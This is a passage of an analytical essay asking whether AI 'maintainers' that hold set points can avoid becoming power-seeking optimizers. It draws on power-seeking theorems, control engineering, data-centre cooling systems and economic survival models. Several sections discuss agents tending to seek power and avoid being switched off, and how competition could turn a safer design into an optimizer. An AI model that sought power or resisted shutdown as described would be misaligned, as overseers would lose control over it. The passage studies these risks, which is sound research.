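### Power-seeking theorems

Mathematical results about power-seeking seem to support the charge that maintainers are disguised optimizers. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that many kinds of agent, including satisficers, tend to keep their options open. Their simplest example is a Pac-Man game with three endings, in which Pac-Man dies at once, gets a cherry or gets an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. An agent that picks the best ending stays alive in four of the six, because two of the three endings require staying alive. A satisficer that picks at random among endings worth at least 3 always stays alive in two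 cases and has an even chance of doing so in the other four, so it is never more likely to die than to survive.

The general theorem covers *retargetable* agents, meaning that changing the numbers that describe their aim can redirect them from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose one choice leads to a set of outcomes containing n copies of the set that another choice leads to. Across all the ways of shuffling the numbers that describe the agent's aim, the agent favors the choice with more outcomes at least n times as often as it favors the other. Turner and Tadepalli proved this for satisficers and for *quantilizers*, which choose at random from the best few per cent of their options, so settling for less than the best doesn't remove the tendency.

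The proof works by counting outcomes. Averaged over the six cases, the optimizer and the satisficer both survive two-thirds of the time, and so would an agent that picked an outcome by rolling a die. The theorem therefore follows from the number of options and doesn't require the agent to have a drive for power.

The satisficer in the theorem also differs from a maintainer in having no preference for leaving things alone. Suppose the waterworks system can stay idle, buy the utility to the east or buy the utility to the west, and these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Across the six possible orders, an optimizer stays idle in a third of cases, and so, on average, does the random satisficer. A maintainer that stays idle whenever idling is worth at least 3 does so in two-thirds. By Turner and Tadepalli's definition, this maintainer is not retargetable from idling to buying, so their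 theorem doesn't apply to it. It would still buy a utility if the current situation were unacceptable and only a purchase would fix it.

Turner and Tadepalli list agents that are not retargetable as an exception. They also worry less about agents when changing the aim redirects only their actions and not the final outcomes, but they think such agents are less useful. They expect better training methods to produce more retargetable agents. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, so no choice of reward can direct it to treasure elsewhere. A newer algorithm, Go-Explore, can search the level, and its designers can direct it almost anywhere. Similarly, a controller built for one waterworks can do little else, while a general system that customers can set to maintain anything would be much easier to redirect towards a set point that requires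 power.

Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that results of this kind don't establish that AI is likely to disempower humanity. Most of Thorstad's criticism concerns earlier theorems, including one by Turner and others about agents that choose optimally. An agent may find power useful without doing whatever it takes to get it, just as most people want money but don't rob banks. Counting all the ways to shuffle a reward also ignores the people who choose it. If someone can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her, most of the options are immoral, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to choose one.

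Thorstad also argues that the counting argument can be used to predict harmless behavior. In Turner's earlier work, agents tend to avoid being switched off because that leads to a single state with no further options. Thorstad replaces the "off" state with a "Dreamland" that an agent can never leave, made up of very many harmless states such as counting sheep. Since Dreamland offers the most options, the same mathematics implies that most agents will go there and stay. The objection that an intelligent agent would see through the trick has to rely on what the agent values rather than on counting. Turner and Tadepalli had speculated that advanced training would produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward, but Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what they proved.

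For maintainers, the strongest part of the criticism concerns the role of designers. Designers choose the set points of a waterworks deliberately, and giving idling a special status changes the result of the theorems' count. But the designer still has to get that preference into a trained system, and neither the theorems nor Thorstad's objections show how hard this is.

### What a maintainer has to know

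The opponent in the 2025 debate also claimed that a maintainer that doesn't work to prevent imbalance would be weak. The opponent accepted that someone could deliberately build an agent with advanced reasoning and only short-term goals, but doubted that training or selection would produce one, because a process that rewards so little ambition would not develop the skills. The defender replied that evolution gave humans advanced skills without making them single-minded maximizers. The opponent answered that people do pursue power, money and security without limit, and that people who don't pursue them this way achieve little. The defender also questioned the definition of power, pointing out that evolution has transformed the planet without any target state.

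Several theorems bear on the narrower question of whether good regulation requires the kind of knowledge that makes long-range planning possible. The oldest is the "good regulator theorem", which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. People often summarize it as saying that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator which makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state in the same way. A valve that stays half open whatever happens would meet that condition without having a useful model of anything.

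Control engineers have a firmer result, the *internal model principle*. In its standard form, a feedback controller can completely cancel a recurring disturbance, despite small errors in its model of the equipment, only if it also contains a model of whatever generates the disturbance. If the city's water use rises and falls every 24 hours, a controller that holds the pressure perfectly steady must contain something that oscillates with the same period, but it doesn't need to represent why people use more water at certain times.

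Richens and colleagues proved a broader result about agents that can carry out many different tasks. Their agents receive goals made up of steps, such as repairing a machine through a fixed series of operations. An agent is competent if its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, for every goal of up to n steps. Anyone who can observe which actions such an agent chooses for different goals can then work out how its surroundings behave. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a given result, the error in the estimate is at most:

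√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a result with a probability of one half and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 when n is 101, and 0.0075 when n is 10,001. The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. The agent probably pursues the one more likely to succeed, so enough of these choices reveal the probabilities. Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a small simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered an accurate model on average, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

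They also proved that the result doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Even a perfect agent of this kind needn't have learned any of the probabilities. A thermostat or a float valve can therefore do its job with no model of the world. A system does need a model if it has to handle many multi-step tasks, such as draining a tank, replacing a filter and restarting the pumps in the right order.

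A maintainer that can handle long and varied repairs has learned much the same facts about the world as an optimizer that can handle them, but it uses those facts for a different purpose. This removes one reason to expect maintainers to be weak. It also makes them easier to misuse. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model can guide an agent towards any well-defined objective, so an owner who wanted to turn a capable maintainer into an optimizer would not have to teach it how the world works.

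The proof assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about its surroundings and that the rules never change, neither of which is true of a city's pipes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings. Richens and colleagues also stress that the world model exists in the agent's pattern of choices, and that their proof doesn't show whether the agent uses it to plan.

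### Copying an optimizer's actions

If knowledge doesn't separate the two designs, perhaps caring about actions instead of results makes an agent less effective. A simple construction shows that it doesn't have to. Take any optimizer A, such as the profit-maximizing waterworks system, and define a second agent that scores each action as follows:

U(action, state) = 1 if A would choose that action in that state, and 0 otherwise

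The second agent places no value on profit, but it sets the same tariffs, mends the same leaks and earns exactly as much as A.

The designers can now add restrictions. Whenever A would do something illegal, the copy scores 1 for doing nothing and 0 for anything else. If A earns 12 million a year, including 1 million from illegal discharges into the river, the copy earns about 11 million, as long as the legal business doesn't depend on the discharges. The loss comes entirely from forbidding the illegal actions, not from the copy caring about actions.

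This argument is about what is possible and leaves out how hard the copy is to build. The copy needs some way to predict what A would do. One way is to train A first and then train the copy to imitate it, which takes roughly two training runs instead of one. A also has to exist for a while, which defeats the purpose if A is dangerous. Designers can also measure profit every day, whereas a court may take years to decide whether an action was legal.

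The copy never stops, so it is not a maintainer either. If A would buy the next town's utility, so would the copy. To become a maintainer, it needs a further restriction, such as "copy A while a reading or forecast is out of bounds, and otherwise do nothing". The restricted copy gives up everything A would have gained while the copy is idle. It may also abandon plans halfway. If A would restore the pressure by digging up a street, fixing the pipe and refilling the hole, the copy could stop as soon as the pressure recovers and leave the hole open. To prevent this, the designers would have to make "no unfinished work" another maintained variable.

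### Which maintainers escape the dilemma

A maintainer that follows a fixed rule can't turn into an optimizer, because it doesn't forecast or choose between plans. It is weak in the sense the opponent meant, but the weakness matters only when it meets a disturbance the rule doesn't cover.

A regulator that forecasts disturbances can be capable and still limited, but it needs an acceptable level of risk, a fixed period to look ahead and a target it can reach. While the target is out of reach, the regulator will behave much like an optimizer, and a determined attacker could keep the target out of reach.

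A homeostatic agent able to run a firm or defend a network needs all of this, as well as a preference for the smallest sufficient action and targets that cover its helpers and its own sensors. The squared-distance and drive-reduction rewards don't supply these features, because under both the agent still gains by making a shortfall ever less likely. A penalty on effort may restrain the agent, but the lazy AI had one too. An agent trained to maximize either reward can therefore be accused of being an optimizer in disguise. That objection doesn't apply to an agent that treats a 0.8 per cent risk as good enough. The arguments show that someone could specify such an agent, but not that ordinary training would produce one.

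## What it costs to hold a set point instead of optimizing

An agent that treats a 0.8 per cent risk as good enough gives up whatever it could have gained by reducing the risk further. Engineers have measured a similar loss for decades in factories and power systems, where operators can either hold a temperature or a flow at a fixed value or keep recalculating the most profitable value as conditions change. Holding it fixed often costs very little, but only if the operators choose the right quantity to hold and its most profitable value doesn't change much.

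### Choosing what to hold constant

*Plantwide control* (Skogestad, 2000), a chemical engineering paper, defines *loss* as the difference between a plant's actual operating cost and the lowest cost achievable under the same conditions. A plant has *self-optimizing control* if constant set points keep this loss acceptably small without anyone having to re-optimize after each disturbance.

A cook who wants a good cake holds the oven at 200°C, and the thermostat makes up for changes in the gas pressure. *Near-optimal operation by self-optimizing control* (Skogestad, 2004) also considers a marathon runner who wants the shortest possible time. Holding a constant speed is a poor plan on a hilly course. Holding a constant heart rate works better because the runner slows down on the climbs without having to calculate anything.

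### How the loss grows

Let u be the setting that the controller can change, d the disturbance and J(u, d) the running cost. Each d has a best setting, u_opt(d). Near that setting, a Taylor expansion approximates the cost:

J(u, d) ≈ J(u_opt, d) + J_u·(u − u_opt) + ½·J_uu·(u − u_opt)²

Here J_u is the slope of the cost at the best setting, and J_uu is its curvature. The slope is zero, because otherwise a small move in one direction would lower the cost and the setting would not be the best. Subtracting the lowest possible cost leaves the loss:

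L ≈ ½·J_uu·(u − u_opt(d))²

Small errors therefore cause very little loss, but doubling the error quadruples the loss. The formula doesn't apply when the best setting lies at a limit, but those cases are easier. For example, a driver who wants to get down a straight road as fast as the law allows should hold the speed limit, and loses nothing by never recalculating.

Holding a set point eventually loses far more when the best setting drifts steadily away than when it fluctuates around the set point. Suppose that u is a pump setting at a waterworks, measured from its normal position, and that the loss is (u − d)² when the best setting is d. The operators fix u at 0. If d fluctuates around 0 with a standard deviation of 3, the average loss is 9, however many years the pump runs. If d instead starts at 0 and drifts by 1 a month, the loss is 1 after the first month, 144 after a year and 576 after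 two.

Occasional corrections remove most of the loss from drift. Without corrections, month-end losses add up to 650 over the first year. If someone moves the setting to its current best value after every third month, the total is 56.

A controller that holds the right measurement constant can also follow drift without anyone revising its set point. Skogestad compared three measurements for a plant with the same cost function, and the table applies them to the waterworks example. The losses from swings and drift assume a perfect gauge. The last column shows the loss from a gauge error of 1 with no swings or drift.

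| Signal held at 0 | Average loss from swings | Loss after a year of drift | Loss from gauge error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20u | 9 | 144 | 0.0025 |
| 10u − 5d | 2.25 | 36 | 0.01 |
| 0.1(u − d) | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Holding the first signal constant is the same as keeping the pump at one setting. The last signal measures the distance from the best setting, so a controller that holds it at 0 follows any drift perfectly if the gauge is accurate. But the signal is so faint that a gauge error of 1 throws the pump setting off by 10. A saboteur who could shift the gauges slightly would therefore do the most damage to a plant that holds this signal. For disturbances of up to 1 combined with gauge errors of up to 1, Skogestad found that the mixed signal had the smallest worst-case loss, 0.36, compared with 1.10 for the first signal and 100 for the last.

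*Generalized Global Self-Optimizing Control for Chemical Processes* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, there is always some combination of measurements that, if held constant, keeps the plant at its optimum for every disturbance considered. Holding that combination constant also takes less computation than continually re-optimizing. The proof applies only once the plant has settled after a change.

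### When the obvious set point fails

Holding the desired result constant can be the worst choice. Skogestad studied a reactor that turns an ingredient A into a product B, some of which then turns into waste. In normal conditions the highest achievable share of B is 20 per cent. Skogestad calculated the loss from holding each of eight quantities constant while the feed and the reaction speeds changed and the measurements contained errors. Holding the average time that material spends in the reactor constant lost only 0.10 percentage points of B on average. Holding the share of B at 20 per cent failed because the reactor could reach only 15 per cent with a poorer feed. Full pressure in the hillside district was also an unreachable target.

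Skogestad adds that the loss generally doesn't show when a set point is approaching the limit of what is possible. A maintainer can therefore have a low loss right until it can no longer do its job, so a low loss is not evidence that it is in a winning region.

The best quantity to hold also depends on details that are hard to guess. When Skogestad changed the feed so that it contained some B instead of waste, the ranking almost reversed, and holding the time in the reactor constant lost 0.81 points instead of 0.10. Designers of a maintainer therefore have to do some of the optimization in advance, and may have to repeat it when the job changes.

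Price changes can also make a set point out of date. In another of Skogestad's examples, a distillation column separates propylene from propane and earns about $4.50 a minute. Holding the ratio of recycled liquid to feed constant keeps the loss from changes in the feed's composition below one cent a minute. But if energy becomes five times as expensive, the most profitable level of propylene left in the propane rises from 4 to 14 per cent. The column behaves exactly as before, so nobody can tell from measurements inside it that its set points are out of date. In *Work on self-optimizing control*, Skogestad suggests working out the best set points for different prices in advance so that a fast controller can switch between them, though this helps only with changes that somebody foresaw.

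### Tracking control against economic control

The closest engineering comparison between a maintainer and an optimizer uses *model predictive control*. At each step, the controller predicts the results of many possible plans, carries out the first action of the best one and plans again. A tracking controller scores plans by how close they stay to a set point, usually penalizing the squared distance from it, as the reward formula of Pihlakas and Three Laws does. An economic controller scores plans by how little money or energy they use. Both can forecast, so any difference in their results comes mostly from their different aims.

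*Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (2023) includes a theorem that an economic controller's average performance is no worse than that of any tracking controller. Performance is measured by economic cost, which only the economic controller is designed to reduce, so the size of the advantage is more informative than which controller does better.

In a small direct-current electricity grid, the advantage depended on how much went wrong. *On MPC-based Strategies for Optimal Voltage References in DC Microgrids* (2023) measured how much more energy the grid lost in transmission under tracking control than under economic control:

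| Conditions | Extra transmission losses with tracking |
|---|---|
| Normal running | 0.2% |
| Small random changes in demand | 2.6% |
| Sudden jumps in demand | 9.3% |
| Failure of a power line | 15.6% |

The tracking controller used voltages that its designers had calculated beforehand. A larger disturbance moved the best voltages further from those calculated values. This is the pattern the loss formula predicts.

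Differences elsewhere were often smaller. *Periodic optimal control of nonlinear constrained systems using economic model predictive control* (2020) reports that, for a chemical reactor in changing conditions, economic control improved on steady running by 3.4 per cent and tracking control by 2.9 per cent. The optimizer may have no advantage when there is random noise in the system. In *Sensitivity-based dynamic performance assessment for model predictive control with Gaussian noise* (2022), two groups of experiments measured economic performance, and tracking control did about 1 per cent better in one while economic control did about 1 per cent better in the other.

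Holding a set point loses much more performance when the target is badly chosen. *Towards economic NMPC for multi-stage AC optimal power flow* (2018) simulated 48 hours of a power grid with energy storage. A controller that only kept the stored energy near a target level did substantially worse than the economic controller, because storage is useful only if the grid can empty and refill it.

*Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* reports that industry still mostly uses tracking control, even though economic considerations matter a great deal. One obstacle is that economic controllers don't always guarantee stability. They are also harder to monitor, because large swings in temperature or pressure might be saving money or might mean something has broken. With a tracking controller, an operator can treat any large departure from the set point as a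 reason to investigate.

### Who revises the set points

Most large plants use both designs. Skogestad describes a hierarchy whose bottom layer corrects deviations within seconds, while the layers above work over minutes, hours and days, and scheduling at the top works over weeks. Each layer passes set points down to the next. The regulators at the bottom are often PID controllers, which respond to the current error, its sum over time and its rate of change. The optimizer above them may be a program or an engineer who revises the set points once a day.

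Pascual, Romera and colleagues, some of whom work for Barcelona's water company, describe a predictive controller for the city's water network that sets flow targets for the simpler regulators below it. The controller is designed to keep costs low while also keeping stored water at safe volumes.

A single optimizer controlling every valve would do best in theory. Skogestad considers this unlikely in practice, because the optimizer would need an accurate and expensive model of the whole plant and would have no fallback where the model was wrong. Local regulators can handle most disturbances without such a model. Optimizers can also be slow. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the optimizing layer usually has to wait for the plant to settle before calculating new set points. If disturbances arrive faster than the plant settles,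 those set points come too late. Skogestad (2023) gives this as one reason industry uses real-time optimization less than one might expect.

In such a plant, the maintainer and the optimizer have different jobs. The pumps hold 4 bar whoever chose that figure. The waterworks as a whole pursues profit if a profit optimizer revises the target every hour, but it is still a maintainer if the council revises the target every quarter. The competitive question is then who chooses the set points, and how much the owners lose if people do.

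The drifting pump example roughly suggests that a council meeting four times a year could avoid more than 90 per cent of the losses from drift, provided it can identify the best setting. Quarterly revisions reduced the pump's losses for the year from 650 to 56. But if conditions drift ten times as fast, every loss is a hundred times as large, and the same revisions leave losses of 5,600. The owners then have a much stronger reason to let software revise the targets. Wei Dai expected competition to turn a safer design back into an optimizer in this way.

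### Data-centre cooling

AI systems already choose the set points in some cooling plants. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes one that Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind put in direct control of cooling at several data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system picks the combination that should use the least energy while meeting its safety constraints. Over nine months, its improvement on historical cooling efficiency rose from 12 to about 30 per cent.

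Google's system rejects actions whose effects it can't predict with confidence, and a local controller checks every instruction again before carrying it out. Operators can return to the ordinary rules at any time. Google also restricted the system to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings in return for safety.

The 30 per cent figure comes from the company's own comparison with past performance. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a more careful test at a university and a commercial building. For three months at each site, control alternated daily between a learning system and the existing rules, which engineers had just tuned. The researchers then compared hours with similar weather and demand. The learning system used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per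 cent less at the other, while keeping occupants about as comfortable.

The system chose set points for the equipment under 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting conditions. At each step it considered 100,000 permitted combinations of set points, discarded those likely to break a limit on conditions, and usually chose the one with the lowest expected energy use. The limits were hard to write because building managers could recognize unacceptable situations but couldn't list them all beforehand, and some combinations of limits left the system with no permitted action.

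The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment was already running near capacity and there were few options left. On the electricity grid, by contrast, optimizing helped most when conditions were worst. Optimizing helps during a disturbance only if several workable options remain.

Some of the savings may also come from learning rather than from optimizing. The system learned that making the cooling towers work harder could save more energy in the chillers than the extra work used, and a maintainer with a target for total energy use could exploit the same fact. *Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) describes a learning system that regulated temperature and airflow on a server floor more efficiently than the existing PID controllers after a few hours of exploration.

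Field results like these are rare. Of the 28 studies of control methods reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026), 18 tested the methods only in simulation and 5 tested them on physical hardware or in a working facility. The reported savings varied too widely for the reviewers to rank the methods. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that a learning system saved 14 to 21 per cent of energy in one working data centre. It also notes that critics faulted Google's earlier claim of a 40 per cent saving for lacking peer review.

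Such savings are smaller as a share of a business's total costs. If electricity makes up a quarter of a waterworks' costs, a 13 per cent saving on electricity lowers its total costs by about 3 per cent. Whether a rival with costs that much lower could drive the waterworks out of business depends on the market.

### Disturbances are not opponents

Holding a set point loses little partly because weather, worn equipment and changes in demand don't respond to the controller's weaknesses. The pump's average loss of 9 depends on the best setting swinging back towards 0. If an opponent can push the best setting 6 away from normal, which is only two standard deviations, and keep it there, the loss is 36 for as long as the attack lasts. If the council revises the setting to match, the opponent can push the other way the next day, which leaves the pump wrong by 12 and raises the loss to 144. An economic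 controller that recalculated every few minutes would lose less, unless the opponent had also corrupted its measurements. None of the plants and grids above faced anyone trying to do this.

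## Economic models of who survives

Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether competition eventually removes every firm that fails to maximize profit. If it does, a waterworks whose costs are 3 per cent higher than its rival's will close, no matter how steady it keeps the water pressure. The models give different answers, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about bad luck, outside funding and room to grow.

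### The market selection hypothesis

Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of the argument in 1953. He argued that a firm prospers and can expand when its behaviour happens to match profit maximization, whatever its managers think they are doing. Otherwise it loses resources and can continue only with outside money, such as a subsidy. This is the *market selection hypothesis*, and economists have used it to justify treating firms in general as maximizers. Hendrycks's argument about AI systems has much the same form.

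Alchian (1950) had already made a weaker claim in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. A firm survives by making a positive profit, which requires it to do better than its actual competitors, which may be far from perfect. On this view, the waterworks can survive with its higher costs until a rival pushes the price of water below those costs.

Alchian also warned against inferring skill from long survival, using an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops as soon as both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and after a thousand years a dozen or so. A maintainer's century of running a utility would therefore be little evidence of skill unless one knew how many others had started. Alchian added that the more uncertain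 the world is, the more likely profits are to go to venturesome and lucky people instead of careful ones, which is discouraging for a cautious design.

The economist Sidney Winter objected that Alchian had not explained how successful behaviour lasts and spreads. If a firm makes money by accident, its rivals don't know what to copy. Winter also expected selection to be weak wherever competition is weak. Hodgson's *Optimisation and Evolution* (1994) describes Winter's 1964 critique of Friedman as an attempt to identify when selection could favour maximizers. The objection about copying is weaker for AI, because a developer can copy a trained system exactly without knowing why it works.

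Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, quote Nelson and Winter's further objection that the most profitable way to run a firm may change with market conditions. A waterworks that keeps its reservoir low might earn more in wet years and less in dry ones, so selection would favour different firms at different times.

### Why a profit maximizer goes bankrupt

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reached almost the opposite conclusion to Friedman's. In their model a firm's cash reserve at time t is

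Y(t) = y + X(t) − W(t)

where y is the starting cash, X is everything the firm has earned so far and W is everything it has paid out. In the simplest version, earnings fluctuate at random around an average of m a year with variance s. The firm fails the first time its reserve reaches zero. Profit means the expected total of payouts to the owners, discounted at an interest rate r. Dutta and Radner count payouts instead of earnings because a firm that maximized discounted earnings would never pay its investors anything.

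The argument then runs:

1. A dollar in the reserve protects the firm against a run of losses, but the owners have to wait for it.
2. The larger the reserve, the less protection another dollar adds.
3. At some level b*, another dollar is worth no more in the reserve than in the owners' hands, so a profit maximizer immediately pays out everything above b*.
4. The reserve therefore never rises above b*, and from there a long enough run of losses can always empty it.
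5. The firm runs this risk again and again, so with probability 1 it fails in finite time.

The level is b* = 2 ln(λ/θ)/(λ + θ), where θ and −λ are the two solutions of ½sx² + mx − r = 0. A firm that starts with a full reserve of b lasts on average (s/2m²)(e^(2mb/s) − 1) − b/m years.

Suppose a waterworks earns $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. A profit maximizer would cap its reserve at $8.4 million and last 121 years on average. The table compares it with firms that start with the same $8.4 million but follow other payout rules.

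| Payout rule | Value of expected payouts | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Pay out everything above $8.4m | $20.0m | 121 years on average |
| Pay out everything above $10.5m | $19.2m | about 360 years |
| Pay out everything above $12.6m | $17.8m | about 1,050 years |
| Pay out everything above $16.8m | $14.8m | about 8,500 years |
| Pay $0.5m a year and keep the rest | $9.4m | 88% chance of never failing |

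The last row uses Dutta and Radner's formula for a firm that pays out a constant w per year, with w below m. Such a firm survives forever with probability 1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/s).

The table supports maintainers less than the theorem seems to. Like the profit maximizer, a maintainer with a fixed set point for its cash pays out any excess, so it is also certain to fail eventually. Only the firm in the last row can last forever, because its reserve can grow without limit, but such a firm is hardly a maintainer. A maintainer can still extend its life by choosing a higher cap, and as with set points in chemical plants, a small departure from the optimum sacrifices little. Keeping 25 per cent more cash than the profit maximizer costs the owners about 4 per cent of their payouts' value and triples the firm's expected life.

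These lifetimes depend heavily on how impatient the owners are. If they discount the future at 20 per cent a year instead of 5, the profit maximizer caps its reserve at $3.6 million and lasts about six and a half years.

### What the theorem requires

In the general version of the model, managers also choose how much risk to take. Near bankruptcy, a profit maximizer behaves as though it cared only about survival and picks the option with the highest ratio of average earnings to variance. At its cap, it picks the option with the highest average earnings, however risky. The theorem requires that every option carry some risk, that some option always have positive average earnings, and that the firm's value change smoothly with its reserve.

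The theorem also requires that another dollar of capital always add less to the firm's best yearly earnings than the interest on that dollar. Dutta and Radner note that without some such limit, the maximum profit would be either infinite or zero. This condition excludes the optimizers that people worry about most. A company that can keep buying utilities at the same rate of return has no reason to cap its capital, so the theorem doesn't apply to it until it runs out of room to grow.

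Rescues must also be limited, because the firm can go on indefinitely if its backers refill the reserve after every run of losses. Dutta and Radner argue that if each rescue costs more than the last, the owners will eventually prefer to scrap the firm.

A firm that keeps extra cash still has to attract investors. Suppose a firm could return $1.50 in discounted payouts for every dollar invested if it maximized profit, but competition for funds requires only $1.20. It can then pay out 80 per cent of the maximum and keep the other 20 per cent. Dutta and Radner prove that such a firm has a positive chance of lasting forever if its manager takes no pay at first and later switches to steady payouts below average earnings.

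Firms have this slack when very few can offer the highest possible return, or when founders can recover all the costs of starting a firm. If there are enough equally good firms to absorb all the available money, investors fund only profit maximizers, and every funded firm eventually fails.

Dutta and Radner also let new firms enter at regular intervals. If each group of entrants includes, on average, at least one funded firm that never fails, the number of these permanent firms grows without limit while the number of profit maximizers levels off, so profit maximizers eventually become a negligible fraction of all firms. This can take a very long time. Suppose ten profit maximizers and one permanent firm enter each year. If the profit maximizers last 121 years on average, their number levels off at about 1,210, and the permanent firms need about 1,210 years to match it. If the profit maximizers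 last six and a half years, the permanent firms catch up in 65 years.

In all these versions, a firm's earnings don't depend on how many rivals it has. Dutta and Radner's preliminary work suggested that when firms compete for customers, profit maximizers aren't certain to fail but aren't guaranteed to outlast other firms.

Large reserves can also attract a buyer. In the example, a waterworks that has filled a $16.8 million reserve is worth $21.8 million to its owners if it keeps its rule. A buyer who paid out the surplus and then maximized profit would value it at $28.4 million. If the reserve were capped at $10.5 million, the buyer would gain only about $0.8 million, which might not cover the cost of a takeover. Dutta and Radner leave takeovers out of the model, but they expect the threat of a takeover to limit hoarding, though it may not end it.

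### People in the manager's position

In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, Oprea (2014) gave people in a laboratory much the same decision. Each subject controlled a cash reserve that fluctuated randomly in near-continuous time, and earned money by withdrawing from it. Withdrawing more raised the risk of bankruptcy.

Oprea's subjects moved decisively towards the most profitable policy when it also gave a high chance of survival. When it gave a low chance, they persistently kept more cash than was good for their earnings. The waterworks with patient owners, which lasts 121 years, resembles the first case, and the one with impatient owners, which lasts six and a half years, resembles the second.

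Ordinary caution about money can't explain the hoarding. Oprea's online supplement shows that hoarders faced more variation in their total earnings than they would have under the most profitable policy. They seem to have wanted the firm to survive for its own sake, or to have used survival as a rule of thumb. Some real firms may keep large reserves for the same reasons. If so, those firms' record is a poor guide to an economy run by AI managers, because training a system only on payouts would not encourage the same habit.

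### Growing faster than a survivor

A firm can avoid bankruptcy forever and still end up with almost none of the market. Dutta and Radner mention a 1992 model of competition by Dutta and Sundaram in which firms that aim to survive become the great majority, while the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth.

A repeated bet shows how this can happen. Each round, a player has a 60 per cent chance of doubling the stake and a 40 per cent chance of losing it. A player who wants the highest expected wealth stakes everything every time, because each dollar staked returns $1.20 on average. After ten rounds the expected wealth is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 times the starting amount. But the chance that the player has any money left is only 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The average is high only because a player who wins all ten rounds has 1,024 times the starting amount.

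A player who stakes a fraction f of their wealth each round multiplies that wealth by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. If the chance of winning is 60%, wealth typically grows over many rounds by a factor of (1 + f)^0.6 × (1 − f)^0.4 per round, which is highest when f is 0.2.

| Share of wealth staked | Typical growth per round | Typical wealth after 100 rounds, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
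| 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 1.5% | 4.5 |
| 20% | 2.0% | 7.5 |
| 40% | −0.2% | 0.8 |
| 100% | – | 0 |

The player who stakes nothing always survives. But if that player starts with as much wealth as one who stakes 20 per cent, the non-bettor typically holds about 12 per cent of their joint wealth after 100 rounds. The non-bettor has about an 18 per cent chance of being ahead at that point, and a negligible chance after 1,000 rounds.

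The player who stakes everything is optimizing expected wealth and goes broke. A maintainer has more to fear from the player who stakes 20 per cent to optimize long-run growth. The maintainer's best defence is probably to accept some growth. Staking 10 per cent gives three-quarters of the best growth rate. Against the player who stakes 20 per cent, a maintainer who does this typically holds 38 per cent of their combined wealth after 100 rounds, though that share shrinks towards zero over time.

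### Which investors come to own the market

Blume and Easley's 2002 model supports Friedman more than Dutta and Radner's does, because it leaves out bad luck and diminishing returns. Each firm has one owner, can't borrow, and grows only by reinvesting its own revenue. Whether a firm keeps its share of all capital depends on its return multiplied by its owner's *discount factor*, the value the owner places now on a dollar next year. If the result stays lower for one firm than for another by a steady margin, the first firm's share shrinks to nothing.

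Suppose an optimizer turns each dollar invested into $1.05 a year later, and a maintainer turns it into $1.04. If their owners are equally patient, the maintainer's capital relative to the optimizer's falls by about 1 per cent a year, halving in roughly 72 years. But suppose the maintainer's owner is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.97 against 0.95 for the optimizer's owner. Multiplying each return by the owner's discount factor gives about 1.009 for the maintainer and 0.998 for the optimizer. The maintainer then drives out the optimizer, because the maintainer's owner spends less and reinvests more. A city that intends to keep its waterworks for generations might be this patient, but it would also have to let the waterworks keep its surplus, and there would have to be somewhere to invest it.

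The result changes when firms can raise money from outside. If every investor judges firms correctly, nobody funds the less profitable ones, so there are none for selection to remove. But Blume and Easley give examples in which investors disagree, and those with mistaken expectations keep less profitable firms alive indefinitely and may even grow richer doing so.

In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) found that when consumers trade in *complete markets*, where people can buy and sell claims on every possible event, only patience and accurate beliefs determine who survives. Other differences in what people value don't matter. They later added that the survival conditions they and others had derived are necessary but not sufficient. In *incomplete markets*, where some of these claims are missing, what people value can affect survival too, and the market selection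 hypothesis fails.

The repeated bet shows how incomplete markets can matter. Both players know the odds, but they can only trade by betting, so the player who dislikes risk can't sell a share of the gamble. A maintainer would usually face the same limit, since nobody sells insurance against every burst main or change in the law, and its survival would then depend on its aims as well as its forecasts.

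### When a maintainer needs to keep its share

A maintainer with its own customers only needs to survive. For example, a waterworks with a legal monopoly only has to cover its costs, however rich other companies become. The same is true of most local services that buyers can't easily replace.

A maintainer's share of wealth becomes important when it has to bid against richer rivals for something scarce. Suppose the two players from the bet spend all their wealth on computer chips, and the supply of chips is fixed. The non-bettor's share of the chips typically falls from half to 12 per cent after 100 rounds. If its job needs 10 per cent of the chips, it typically can no longer do the job after about 109 rounds, although it has lost no money.

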